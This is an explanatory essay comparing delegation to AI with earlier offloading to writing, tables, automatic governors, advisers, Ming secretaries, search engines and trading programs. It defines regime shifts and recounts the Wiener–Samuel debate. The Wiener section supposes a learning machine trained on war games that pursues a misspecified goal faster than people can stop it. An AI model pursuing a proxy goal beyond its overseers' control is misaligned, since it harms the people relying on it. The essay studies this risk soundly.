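# Is delegation to AI a regime shift or a continuation of earlier technological offloading?

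## What offloading, delegation and regime shift mean

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task and some say over how to do it, such as letting a chatbot draft a contract or a program book a holiday. People handed over mental work long before computers existed, by writing lists, hiring clerks and consulting lawyers. Psychologists, computer scientists and social scientists disagree about whether AI continues that history or starts something for which it is a poor guide. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "offloading", "delegation" and especially "regime shift" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

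### Offloading and delegation

The usual definition of offloading comes from psychology. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as the use of "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that the task takes less mental effort. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. The definition doesn't limit how sophisticated an external aid can be, so using a shopping list and using a chatbot both qualify.

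Some writers find that use of the word too broad. The cognitive psychologist Paul Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, would reserve "offloading" for storage, as when someone jots down intermediate results and goes on thinking, and call handing over the thinking itself "outsourcing". Natalie Wexler, in *Is Relying on AI Cognitive “Offloading” or “Outsourcing”?*, agrees but concedes that many studies treat the two words as synonyms.

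Delegation needs another party. The theory of delegation that AI researchers still cite dates from the late 1990s, when designers of software agents wanted to know what it means for one program to act for another, or for a person. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued that the notion of an agent already rests on that of a task done on someone's behalf. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) described the minimal case, in which A needs some action of B's and builds it into A's own plan. B need not know about this, and a person can even delegate in this sense to a thing without a mind. In a stricter form, B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task.

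For AI, the most useful part of their theory concerns how fully the delegator specifies the task. In closed delegation the delegate carries out specified steps, while in open delegation it receives a goal and uses its own knowledge and some discretion to choose the steps. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. One reason to delegate openly, Falcone and Castelfranchi point out, is that the delegator often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify every step. However, a delegate that is better at solving problems for itself is also more likely to do something other than what the delegator had in mind, including more than it was asked to do.

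None of this yet involves authority. Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* distinguishes basic delegation, which is counting on someone else's action, from institutional delegation, in which the delegator also empowers the delegate and passes on resources and some responsibility. Recent work on AI has taken up the institutional notion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, sets clear roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and gives the parties grounds to trust one another. This describes delegation done well, and someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and acts on the reply meets few of these conditions. The core of the definition still holds,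 however. To delegate is to give another party a task and some authority over how to do it.

Verification is the delegator's effort to find errors in the delegate's work before relying on it. Falcone and Castelfranchi list the possible arrangements, in which the delegator checks the work, a third party does, the delegate checks its own work, or nobody does. They add that the choice is often left unstated, which is relevant when people delegate to a machine they have got used to.

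Offloading and delegation only partly overlap. Writing a shopping list offloads memory but doesn't delegate anything. Paying a gardener to dig a hole is delegation, though it saves little mental effort. The dispute about AI concerns cases that are both, in which someone hands mental work to another party that has discretion.

### Planning one journey in four ways

Suppose a woman in Leeds has to reach a wedding in a Cornish village by noon on Saturday.

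A paper map spares her from having to remember where the roads run. She still decides whether to drive, which roads to take, when to leave and where to stop, and she checks her choices against the signposts as she goes. She relies on the cartographer, but the cartographer has never heard of her, so she delegates only in the thin sense.

A route-finding device takes over the choice of roads. The driver enters her destination and perhaps a preference for the fastest route. She still decides whether and when to drive, and if she ignores an instruction, the device computes a new route. She would soon notice a gross error, for example from road signs for the wrong region, but she has no traffic data of her own, so it is harder for her to judge whether the route really is the fastest. The delegation looks open to the driver, who named a result and left the steps to the device, but closed to the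 programmer, because the device runs a fixed procedure on a chosen quantity, such as travel time. Machines were therefore choosing people's steps, in a narrow way, before anyone had a chatbot.

A human travel agent takes over more of the work. The woman says she hates flying, her grandmother is coming, and she can spend £400. The agent picks the means of transport, the departure and the hotel, and may spot something she missed, such as that the village has no taxis. She still sets the goal and the budget, and she makes the final decision. She can read the itinerary before paying, ask why it has two changes of train, or get a quote elsewhere. If the booking turns out wrong, she has a person to complain to and a firm that owes her something.

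An AI agent can take the same request. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or decisions in response to instructions. An AI agent, usually built on such a model, takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Here it searches timetables, compares prices, fills in forms and pays. If the woman insists on approving the itinerary first, she decides about as much as she did with the travel agent. If she hands over her card details and goes to bed, she has decided only the goal, the budget and the permissions. She can still check the dates and prices easily, but she would have to repeat much of the search to find out whether the AI agent overlooked a much better connection.

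Tomašev and colleagues supply terms for what has changed. Tasks differ in verifiability, meaning how difficult the result is to validate and how many resources that takes, and in reversibility, meaning how far the effects can be undone. An AI agent that drafts an itinerary and a minute later buys a non-refundable ticket calls for different precautions at each step, because only the draft is reversible. The agent may also pass the hotel search to another AI agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi foresaw in 1999 that when delegates each receive part of a plan and fill in their own steps, nobody may fully know the whole plan.

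How open a task is depends on the request, not on whether a human or a machine carries it out. The woman could tell the AI agent to buy one seat on the 9.14 and do nothing else, and she could leave the choices to the human travel agent.

It is less clear how responsibility works when people delegate to AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe delegation to human advisers as partial, open to challenge and tied to structures of accountability, and they worry that delegation to language models may lack all three features. They also use "AI delegation" more narrowly than Tomašev and colleagues do, excluding uses such as asking a chatbot for background. In their sense, a person delegates when they adopt an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives,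 or reduced deliberation.

The DeepMind sense of delegation and the narrow sense cover different cases. If a woman authorises an AI agent to book her trip and then checks every line, she has delegated only in the DeepMind sense. A man who stops taking his tablets because a chatbot advised it has delegated only in the narrow sense, since he never authorised the chatbot to do anything. Any figure for how much people delegate to AI therefore depends on which sense the survey used.

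### Three senses of "regime shift"

People who call delegation to AI a regime shift may mean that it has crossed a threshold, that a trend has broken, or that the old concepts and safeguards no longer apply.

The threshold sense of "regime shift" comes from ecology. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) observe in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that gradual pressure does not always produce gradual change. Some ecosystems respond smoothly, while others hardly change until the pressure nears a critical level, then change fast. In the most troublesome cases, two different states are stable under the same conditions, and which one the ecosystem is in depends on its history.

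Shallow lakes are the standard example of a regime shift. In their natural state they usually have clear water and plenty of underwater plants. Nutrients from human activity flow in for years with little visible effect, until the water abruptly turns murky with algae and most of the plants disappear. Cutting pollution back to its level just before the collapse often fails to clear the lake, and nutrients have to fall much further. This is called hysteresis, which means that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old behaviour. It arises because each state maintains itself. Plants hold the sediment down and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Without plants, fish eat the fleas and stir up the mud, and the murky water keeps new plants from growing. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands turned murky in the late 1960s and early 1970s and cleared only in the 1990s, after a gradual reduction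 in phosphorus.

Scheffer and colleagues capture the pattern in a small model:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the level of nutrients suspended in algae, and so a measure of murkiness; a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which they leave the water, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. The function f rises from low to high around x = h, more steeply for larger p. Without recycling, the lake has one equilibrium, x = a/b, and murkiness rises and falls with the inflow. Two stable states are possible only if recycling can increase faster than removal as x grows, meaning the maximum of r·f′(x) exceeds b.

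Suppose, for illustration, that b, r and h equal 1 and p equals 8. As the inflow a rises slowly from zero, the lake stays fairly clear until a reaches about 0.66, where x jumps from roughly 0.77 to 1.64. When the inflow falls again, the lake stays murky until a drops to about 0.39. At an inflow of 0.5, the lake may be clear or murky, so its state can't be determined from the inflow alone.

The corresponding question for delegation is whether people could go back to doing the work themselves. An office that gave its bookkeeping to a machine and later switched the machine off would show hysteresis if it couldn't resume its old routine because the old bookkeepers had left and nobody had trained new ones. If it could resume that routine, it might still have crossed a threshold, but one it could cross in both directions. Ecologists apply the term "regime shift" to both cases, and Walker and Meyers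 (2004) include thresholds with and without alternative stable states in their database.

Hysteresis is hard to demonstrate. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, warn that a jump in the data does not establish it, since the cause may have jumped too. They treat field observations as hints and put more weight on experiments. Researchers can start the same system from different states and see whether it ends in different places, disturb it briefly and see whether the effect lasts, or raise the pressure and then lower it to see whether the system retraces its path. A lasting effect also takes years to confirm. Lake Zwemlust, also Dutch, stayed clear for six years after a temporary reduction of its fish stock, then began returning to its earlier state. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain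 long-term patterns*, dispute the lake example's value for explaining long-run records of chlorophyll, the pigment in algae, in shallow lakes.

A structural break, a more modest concept from time-series statistics, is a point in a series after which the old trend no longer fits the data. To look for one, an analyst fits a single trend to the whole period, then separate trends before and after a suspected date, and tests whether the separate trends reduce the error by more than chance would. The analyst needs a measure that stayed the same throughout and enough observations on each side. It also helps to have picked the date for some independent reason, because anyone who searches a noisy series for its most break-like point will find one. Rapid growth alone doesn't show a break, since a quantity that doubles every year for twenty years has a constant growth rate. Finding a break also doesn't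 establish what caused it or whether it will reverse.

A change in kind happens when concepts, safeguards or institutions that used to work no longer apply. No trend line can establish whether one has happened. Anyone who claims it has must name a particular safeguard, say what condition it depended on, and show that the condition no longer holds. Suppose a refund rule protects travellers on the assumption that a person read the terms before agreeing to them. If AI agents do the agreeing, the assumption fails. A small amendment might still rescue the rule, and the argument usually gets difficult here because people disagree about how much an old safeguard can be amended before it counts as a new one.

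A change can be a regime shift in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, the share of drivers who use route-finding devices might rise by two percentage points a year until phone makers put a free one on every handset, and then by ten points a year. The series would have a structural break. There need not be a threshold in the ecological sense, because a large change in conditions produced the large effect, and if drivers would return to their maps when the free service ended, there is no hysteresis either. Nothing has changed in kind as long as the traffic laws and the driver's responsibility for the car work as before. Conversely, bookings by AI agents could grow at a steady rate, with no structural break, while the refund rule stopped protecting anyone, which would be a change in kind.

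### The two views

The continuity view holds that delegation to AI extends the earlier pattern of handing mental work to tools, experts and institutions, and differs from it in degree. Its supporters expect familiar responses, such as training, checking and liability rules, to keep working once people adapt them.

Supporters of the regime-shift view think delegation to AI creates a condition that earlier offloading did not. They expect at least some of the familiar responses to fail, or the change to become irreversible, even if each act of delegation resembles an older one.

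## What people handed to tools and institutions before AI

The continuity view and the regime-shift view both depend on a claim about what delegation was like before AI. People had already handed over memory, calculation, the control of physical processes, judgement, and the selection of what to read or buy. This list is not chronological, since kings had secretaries thousands of years before the thermostat was invented.

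### Memory

A notch on a stick records a debt so that its owner doesn't have to remember it. The medieval English Exchequer also made its notches hard to falsify. A clerk cut the sum into a stick and split it lengthwise, and each party kept one half, so a notch added later to one half would not match the other. Writing seems to have begun as a way to record transactions too. The historian of science Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, points out that many of the earliest surviving texts, in Sumerian from about 3500 BCE, read like merchants' receipts for wine and sheepskins.

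The classic complaint about writing is in Plato's *Phaedrus* (274c–275e), a dialogue from the fourth century BCE. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented letters, recommends them to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who learn to write will stop practising their memory because they will trust marks outside themselves, and that Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that Theuth's pupils will read a great deal without a teacher, think they know many things when they are mostly ignorant, and be hard to get along with.

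Socrates adds his own complaint that written words, like the figures in a painting, look alive but can't answer questions. A reader puzzled by a sentence can only reread it. The same text also reaches people who understand the subject and people who don't, and it needs its author to defend it when someone abuses it. Socrates still thinks a text is useful for reminding people of what they already know.

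Thamus was right that writing would weaken memory. The philosopher Appiah recalls in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* that bards once carried whole epics in their heads and West African griots could recite centuries of genealogy. Writing made such feats unnecessary, but it also gave people commentary, jurisprudence, reliable history and science. The point about silence is about catching errors, because readers can't interrupt a text the way listeners can interrupt a speaker who is talking nonsense. Readers caught errors in other ways, by comparing copies, consulting a second author, asking a teacher or publishing a reply. Appiah notes that language models, unlike writing as Socrates described it, answer questions and adjust to the person asking.

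*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) credits printing with collapsing the cost of copying ideas. Printing also changed the pattern of mistakes. A scribe's mistake spoiled one manuscript and any copies made from it, but a typesetter's mistake went into a whole edition. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Such errors are correlated because many readers get them from one source. Uniform copies also made mistakes easier to report and correct, since a single notice could serve everyone who owned the book.

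People still decided what to write down, which books to open and whether to believe them. A marked stick or a book only stores what someone put there, so people were offloading memory while delegating hardly any decisions.

### Calculation

Logarithm tables made arithmetic much easier for people who had to do a lot of it. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a navigator could multiply two long numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and looking up the result in reverse. *A Picture Should Be Worth a Million Numbers*, a 2014 history of calculating aids, says one of the main benefits was that people who weren't mathematical geniuses could attempt complicated calculations, and treats the occasional misprint as a minor drawback. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica went further and promised users of tables "the certainty of accuracy". That certainty depended on other people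 having checked the tables. In 1826 the English writer Thomas Keith objected to new French tables based on a different division of the circle, arguing that the old tables had passed through so many hands that one could depend on them, while the new ones would need great caution.

The engineer Gaspard de Prony produced the most ambitious of the new French tables. He had read Adam Smith on the pin factory, where each worker repeats one small operation, and decided to make logarithms the same way. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled planning his "manufacture" over a few days in the country and then dividing his workers into three sections. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators who knew higher mathematics used the formulas to put starting values on prepared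 sheets. The largest section filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting.

Addition was enough because of the method of differences. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. Someone who knows only the numbers 16, 7 and 2 can add 2 to 7 to get 9, add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25, and continue indefinitely without multiplying. Logarithms don't have constant differences like this, but a polynomial approximates them closely over a short stretch. The middle section therefore supplied a new starting value and new differences for each stretch.

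An error in such a column carries into every later entry. If a worker writes 26 instead of 25, the next square comes out as 37 instead of 36. De Prony had two separate teams do each computation, and the middle section checked their results.

Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, uses the pay lists to correct some legends about the project. Roegel thinks there were never more than 20 or 25 computers (the word then meant a person). De Prony claimed 60 to 80 in 1801 and 150 to 200 in 1832. Perhaps two or three were hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work, though History of Information's *The Tables of de Prony Are Finally Published* gives such hairdressers most of the credit. The team finished the main tables between 1793 and 1796. Then the paper currency collapsed and the printer stopped. The French army's geographers did not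 publish an abridged version until 1891.

De Prony observed that the least intelligent workers returned the sheets with the fewest errors. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators, took this as evidence that a machine could do the job. The delegation was less closed than it looks. Roegel, who went through the manuscripts, found that even additions and subtractions had left a great deal unspecified, and suspects that de Prony realised this too late.

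Calculating machines changed how work was divided at Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for sailors. From 1767 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, gave the calculations to people working at home. For each month he used three people: a "computer", an "anti-computer" who repeated the calculation and a comparer who looked for discrepancies. According to Daston, the office began to bring in calculating machines only around 1930. Until then the superintendent could tell W. F. Doaken, M.A., to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy for the printer four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people did the same job from 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation.

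So an open delegation to one educated man became more than a hundred closed ones. The new arrangement was at least 20 per cent cheaper, but it still took mental effort. Daston argues that the effort moved to the supervisors, who had to cut each problem into steps small enough for a machine and its operator, while the operators still had to concentrate on monotonous work for hours. Skill in calculation declined as skill in breaking problems into procedures grew.

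Slide rules and pocket calculators likewise did the arithmetic for individuals, who still had to choose the calculation and judge the answer. A slide rule gives the digits of a result but not the position of the decimal point. An engineer who multiplied 31 by 42 read off something close to 1.3 and had to know that the answer was about 1,300, so every use included a rough check. A calculator shows the decimal point, which makes the rough check optional. Some engineers feared that number sense would fade, and psychologists have since run experiments to test this.

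### Control of a process

Until James Watt's governor automated the task in the 1780s, an attendant had to watch a steam engine and keep adjusting its valve to hold a constant speed. The governor has two metal balls hanging from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve; when it slows, the reverse happens. A thermostat similarly switches a room's heating on when the temperature falls below a set value and off when it rises above it. The owner still chooses the speed or temperature, and errors are easy to notice because the engine races or the room gets cold. With the governor, the attendant's work shifted from adjusting the valve by feel to setting and maintaining the device.

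The sociologist Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, described such devices as delegates, using a door in Paris as his example. His rule for finding out what a device does is to imagine what people would have to do without it. Without a hinge, they would have to knock a hole in the wall to enter and brick it up behind them. A hinge reduces this to a gentle push, but visitors forget to push the door shut and the heat escapes. The institution could try to discipline every visitor, or it could hire a porter and have only one person to discipline. But a porter is expensive and may fall asleep even after two reliable months. The institution could instead install a mechanical door-closer, which the French call a "groom".

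Latour thinks a porter and a door-closing machine require effort at different times. Most of the effort for a machine goes into installing it, though someone has to oil it afterwards, while the effort for a porter never ends. He also noticed that devices require certain behavior from their users, which he calls prescription. A strong spring slams the door, so regular users learn to pass through quickly and at a distance from one another, while strangers get bloody noses. Engineers solved this with a hydraulic piston that closes the door slowly, so visitors no longer needed that skill.

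Latour uses "delegation" broadly, for any device that turns a large effort into a small one. Even a hinge qualifies, though it makes no decisions. A porter makes some, since he can hold the door for a woman with a pram or refuse a drunk. The mechanical door-closer took over only the part of the porter's job that an engineer could specify. People could also take that task back easily, because they still knew how to shut a door. When the door-closer broke down one February, somebody put up a notice that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed".

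Workers in industrial plants gave up skills that were much harder to recover. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited pulp mills in the American South that were switching to computer control. Appiah reports that operators who had judged the pulp by touch now sat in air-conditioned rooms and read numbers off a screen. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, and one operator compared it to riding a powerful horse while someone behind him held the reins. Pilots had been through a similar change with the autopilot, which in its basic form holds the height and heading the pilot has chosen. They fly less by hand and watch more, and they remain responsible for noticing problems and taking over.

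### Why the remaining human part gets harder

Appiah sees a reassuring pattern in much of this history. Sailors who adopted the sextant lost the older craft of reading the stars, and satellite navigation later displaced the sextant. Each time, individual skill declined while overall performance improved. In a short paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explains when that exchange becomes dangerous. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks, where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by for emergencies.

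She argues that a designer may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched for a year may have become a novice again. If the readings then oscillate, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is controlling it badly. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The operator lacks a sense of the plant's current state, too. People who controlled plants by hand used to arrive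 fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and he needs more skill than usual because the process is behaving strangely.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody still has to notice if it fails. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

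Bainbridge thought a more serious difficulty was that a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company didn't trust his judgement to run the process, it is unclear why it should trust his judgement of the computer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that a monitor needs skill to know what to look for.

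Automating the routine part of an operator's job makes the rest harder, because the routine work kept him in practice, kept his knowledge fresh and kept him aware of what the plant was doing. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

She based her paper's argument on other people's studies and did not test it as a whole. She also limited its scope. If a process can shut down cheaply and safely, it should do so automatically, and nobody needs to stay in practice at controlling it. A broken thermostat therefore raises none of these problems, but an aircraft does because it can't stop in mid-air. For processes that can't shut down this way, she suggested a period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults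 that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on human training, because their operators get the least practice.

The US Naval Academy, for example, acted on this reasoning when it brought back basic navigation by the stars after years of neglect, because it worried that an enemy might jam satellite signals. Appiah remarks that not everyone needs to have a reserve skill, and that a few competent people may be enough to steady a fleet.

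### Judgement

People have long given other people far more discretion than they gave any governor or autopilot. A patient tells a doctor that her back hurts and lets him choose the tests. A client tells a lawyer what she wants from a divorce. Patients and clients choose the adviser, set the goal and can refuse the advice, but they often can't tell whether it is good. Societies have dealt with this by checking the adviser as well as the work, through licences, professional bodies, second opinions and lawsuits. Generalist skills declined. Appiah writes that almost anyone in a small band could track game, gather plants and make fire, whereas a modern person depends on specialists and has to know whom to ask.

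Rulers had the same problem on a larger scale. One Chinese solution, the Ming dynasty practice of *piaoni*, is unusually close to how people now use drafting software. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses it as a model for AI in government. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, who founded the dynasty, abolished the post of chief minister to concentrate all executive power in the throne. All the paperwork then went to the throne too. It was more than one person could get through, so the emperors came to rely on a body of secretaries, the Grand Secretariat.

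Suppose the governor of a flooded province petitions the capital for relief from the autumn tax. A grand secretary reads the petition, considers the precedents and writes a proposed reply on a slip of paper, for instance to remit half the tax. He attaches the slip to the petition and sends both to the emperor, who alone may write in vermilion ink. The emperor can approve the draft, or reject it and write his own reply, and the answer has no force until he does one or the other.

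Formally, the emperor has decided everything. Approving the secretary's draft takes him a moment, but giving a different answer requires him to find out how bad the flood was, what the treasury can spare and what earlier emperors did, work the secretary has already done. With hundreds of petitions waiting, he will do that work for only a few. Niu concludes that the draft in effect became the decision, and quotes the dynasty's official history: "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

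That quotation isn't enough to support the whole conclusion. Scholars compiled the history under the next dynasty, and a high approval rate is ambiguous anyway. Secretaries who wanted to keep their posts had good reason to draft what they expected the emperor to accept, and if they did, his wishes shaped the drafts before he saw them. One would have to look at cases where the emperor and his secretaries disagreed.

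The emperor could catch errors by reading the petition behind the slip or by relying on censors, officials whose job was to criticise other officials. But he lost practice in working out answers himself, and needed instead to be good at judging drafts and the men who wrote them.

Bureaucracies also give people closed tasks. A clerk who applies a table of tax rates has about as much discretion as one of de Prony's human computers. Unlike machines, people could also do work that required discretion, often in the same office on the same day. Some writers argue that bureaucracies and markets already combined great scale with intelligence, which would make AI less novel.

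### Selection

An emperor who relies on drafts also relies on whoever decides which papers reach him. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. According to Niu, the eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and hold others back. They could then influence an emperor's decisions without falsifying anything, for example by holding back news of a famine until he had approved a campaign.

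Search engines perform this kind of selection for anyone with a phone. The user types a query, the program scores an enormous number of pages using rules and statistics that engineers chose, and the user decides which results to open and believe. She can spot a bad result by reading it or trying another source, but it is much harder to notice that a good page is missing, because she would have to know about it already. People became less skilled at using catalogues and printed indexes, and learned instead to write queries and judge unfamiliar sources. Experiments have also examined how searching affects memory for facts.

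A recommender system, such as one that picks the next video, makes suggestions without being asked. The company chooses a quantity to increase, perhaps viewing time, and the program learns from past behaviour which items tend to increase it. The viewer can skip a suggestion, but she chooses neither the goal nor the candidates. The company can find faults by comparing versions, but only faults that affect what it measures. People browse shelves and listings less, and learn instead to train the system with their clicks or to ignore it.

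Traders have handed programs both the choice of trades and their execution. Someone sets a strategy and its limits, and the program decides within them when to buy and sell, faster than anybody can follow. Writing and supervising programs replaced shouting and reading faces on an exchange floor. Errors show up as losses, and firms and exchanges rely on automatic limits to contain them. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program did what it was instructed to do, but the instructions were bad. They set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. US regulators later found that other fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped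 the slide.

### The cases compared

Open delegation is therefore much older than AI, but people delegated this way to other people and to institutions. Delegation to machines was mostly closed, because someone had to write down the procedure, or build it into the hardware, before the machine could do anything.

| Case | What the person still decided | How errors came to light | Skill that declined → what replaced it | Kind of delegation |
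|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and print | What to record, read and believe | Comparing copies, teachers, published replies | Recitation → reading and commentary | Almost none (storage) |
| De Prony's tables | Formulas and starting values | Double computation, checks by the middle section | Calculating whole problems → planning procedures | Closed, to people |
| Slide rule, calculator | Which sum to do, whether the answer is plausible | Rough estimates | Mental arithmetic → setting up problems | Closed, to a machine |
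| Governor, thermostat | Speed or temperature | The engine races, the room gets cold | Tending by hand → setting and maintenance | Closed, to a machine |
| Latour's door-closer | Whether to go in | Draughts, bloody noses | Portering → maintenance | Closed, to a machine |
| Autopilot, automated plant | Targets, when to take over | Alarms and human monitors | Manual control → monitoring and simulator practice | Closed, to a machine |
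| Doctors, lawyers | The goal, whether to take the advice | Second opinions, licensing, courts | General know-how → choosing an adviser | Open, to people |
| *Piaoni* | Final approval | Reading the petition, censors | Composing replies → judging drafts and drafters | Open, to people |
| Search engine | The query, which results to trust | Other sources; omissions mostly stay hidden | Catalogues and indexes → queries | Mostly closed, to a machine |
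| Recommender system | Whether to accept a suggestion | Company tests | Browsing → steering by clicks | Mixed, to a machine |
| Automated trading | Strategy and limits | Losses, automatic halts | Floor trading → writing and supervising programs | Closed or mixed, to a machine |

De Prony's computers are a borderline case because they were people doing work that their employer had reduced to steps. Recommender systems are also a borderline case, this time among machines. The company supplies a goal, and the program finds a way to meet it without an engineer writing rules for which viewer should get which video. Trading programs that learn their tactics from market data are similar, and so, in a weaker sense, are route-finding devices, to which a driver gives only a destination. But each of these machines does only a narrow kind of work. A recommender returns a ranking and a trading program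 returns buy and sell orders, whereas the emperor could ask his secretaries to deal with a flood one day and a border war the next.

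## Earlier disputes over whether machines had changed delegation in kind

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines. Centuries earlier, one of its professors had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals had, that they might yet become conscious, and that many people already spent their lives tending them. A rival writer replied that machines were only limbs kept outside the body, and that a spade lengthened a man's forearm. The professor's argument prevailed, and the country scrapped every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

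*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction, treats Butler's *Erewhon* as an early story about machines turning on their makers. Butler was writing satire, but one of his two Erewhonians holds something like the regime-shift view and the other something like the continuity view. In the 1960s people had the same argument about real computers and made predictions we can check.

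### Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people took this belief to mean that a machine's makers always control it and can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like.

Wiener's argument from speed applies even if machines are no cleverer than people. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but it may finish its task long before they do, and by then their criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. An off switch isn't enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't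 feel where his limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set for maximum output might go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's other argument concerned learning, with checkers as his example. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed weights to features such as pieces gained and mobility, then chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also kept a record of past games and stopped from time to time to work out which weights went best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the man who had written it. He concluded that the makers of such machines no longer have completely effective control over them and no longer understand many of the steps in the machines' decisions.

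Wiener thought it quite possible that a learning machine would one day decide when to launch missiles. It would have to train on war games because it couldn't get enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener therefore argued that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started should be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire. He saw the same difficulty in slavery, where the master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

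Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known learning program for checkers, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

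Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel attributed his loss to his own program to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it complete in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. That explanation may refute Wiener's claim about originality, but it concedes his claim about speed. Samuel had explained where the machine's goals came from, but not whether anybody could catch a mistake in time, which was Wiener's concern. If a person needs years to go through a few seconds of the machine's work, that concern remains even when every step follows from rules that a person wrote.

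On originality, Samuel had the stronger case, at least for the machines of 1960. Many researchers disagreed with him in principle. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) finds that pattern-recognition researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for originality. But Wiener himself admitted that Samuel's checkers program could weigh only a rigid list of factors and was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Its most famous victory, over Robert Nealey, also owed a good deal to a mistake by Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that Chinook, a much stronger program, evaluated the game as a draw until Nealey moved his last rear guard and gave away a king.

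Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. Researchers already had small networks of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. Samuel thought that nobody knew enough about the brain's wiring to build anything comparable, and that doing so was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also thought people would keep control, since they could improve such a machine only by understanding thought better, which would also help them control it.

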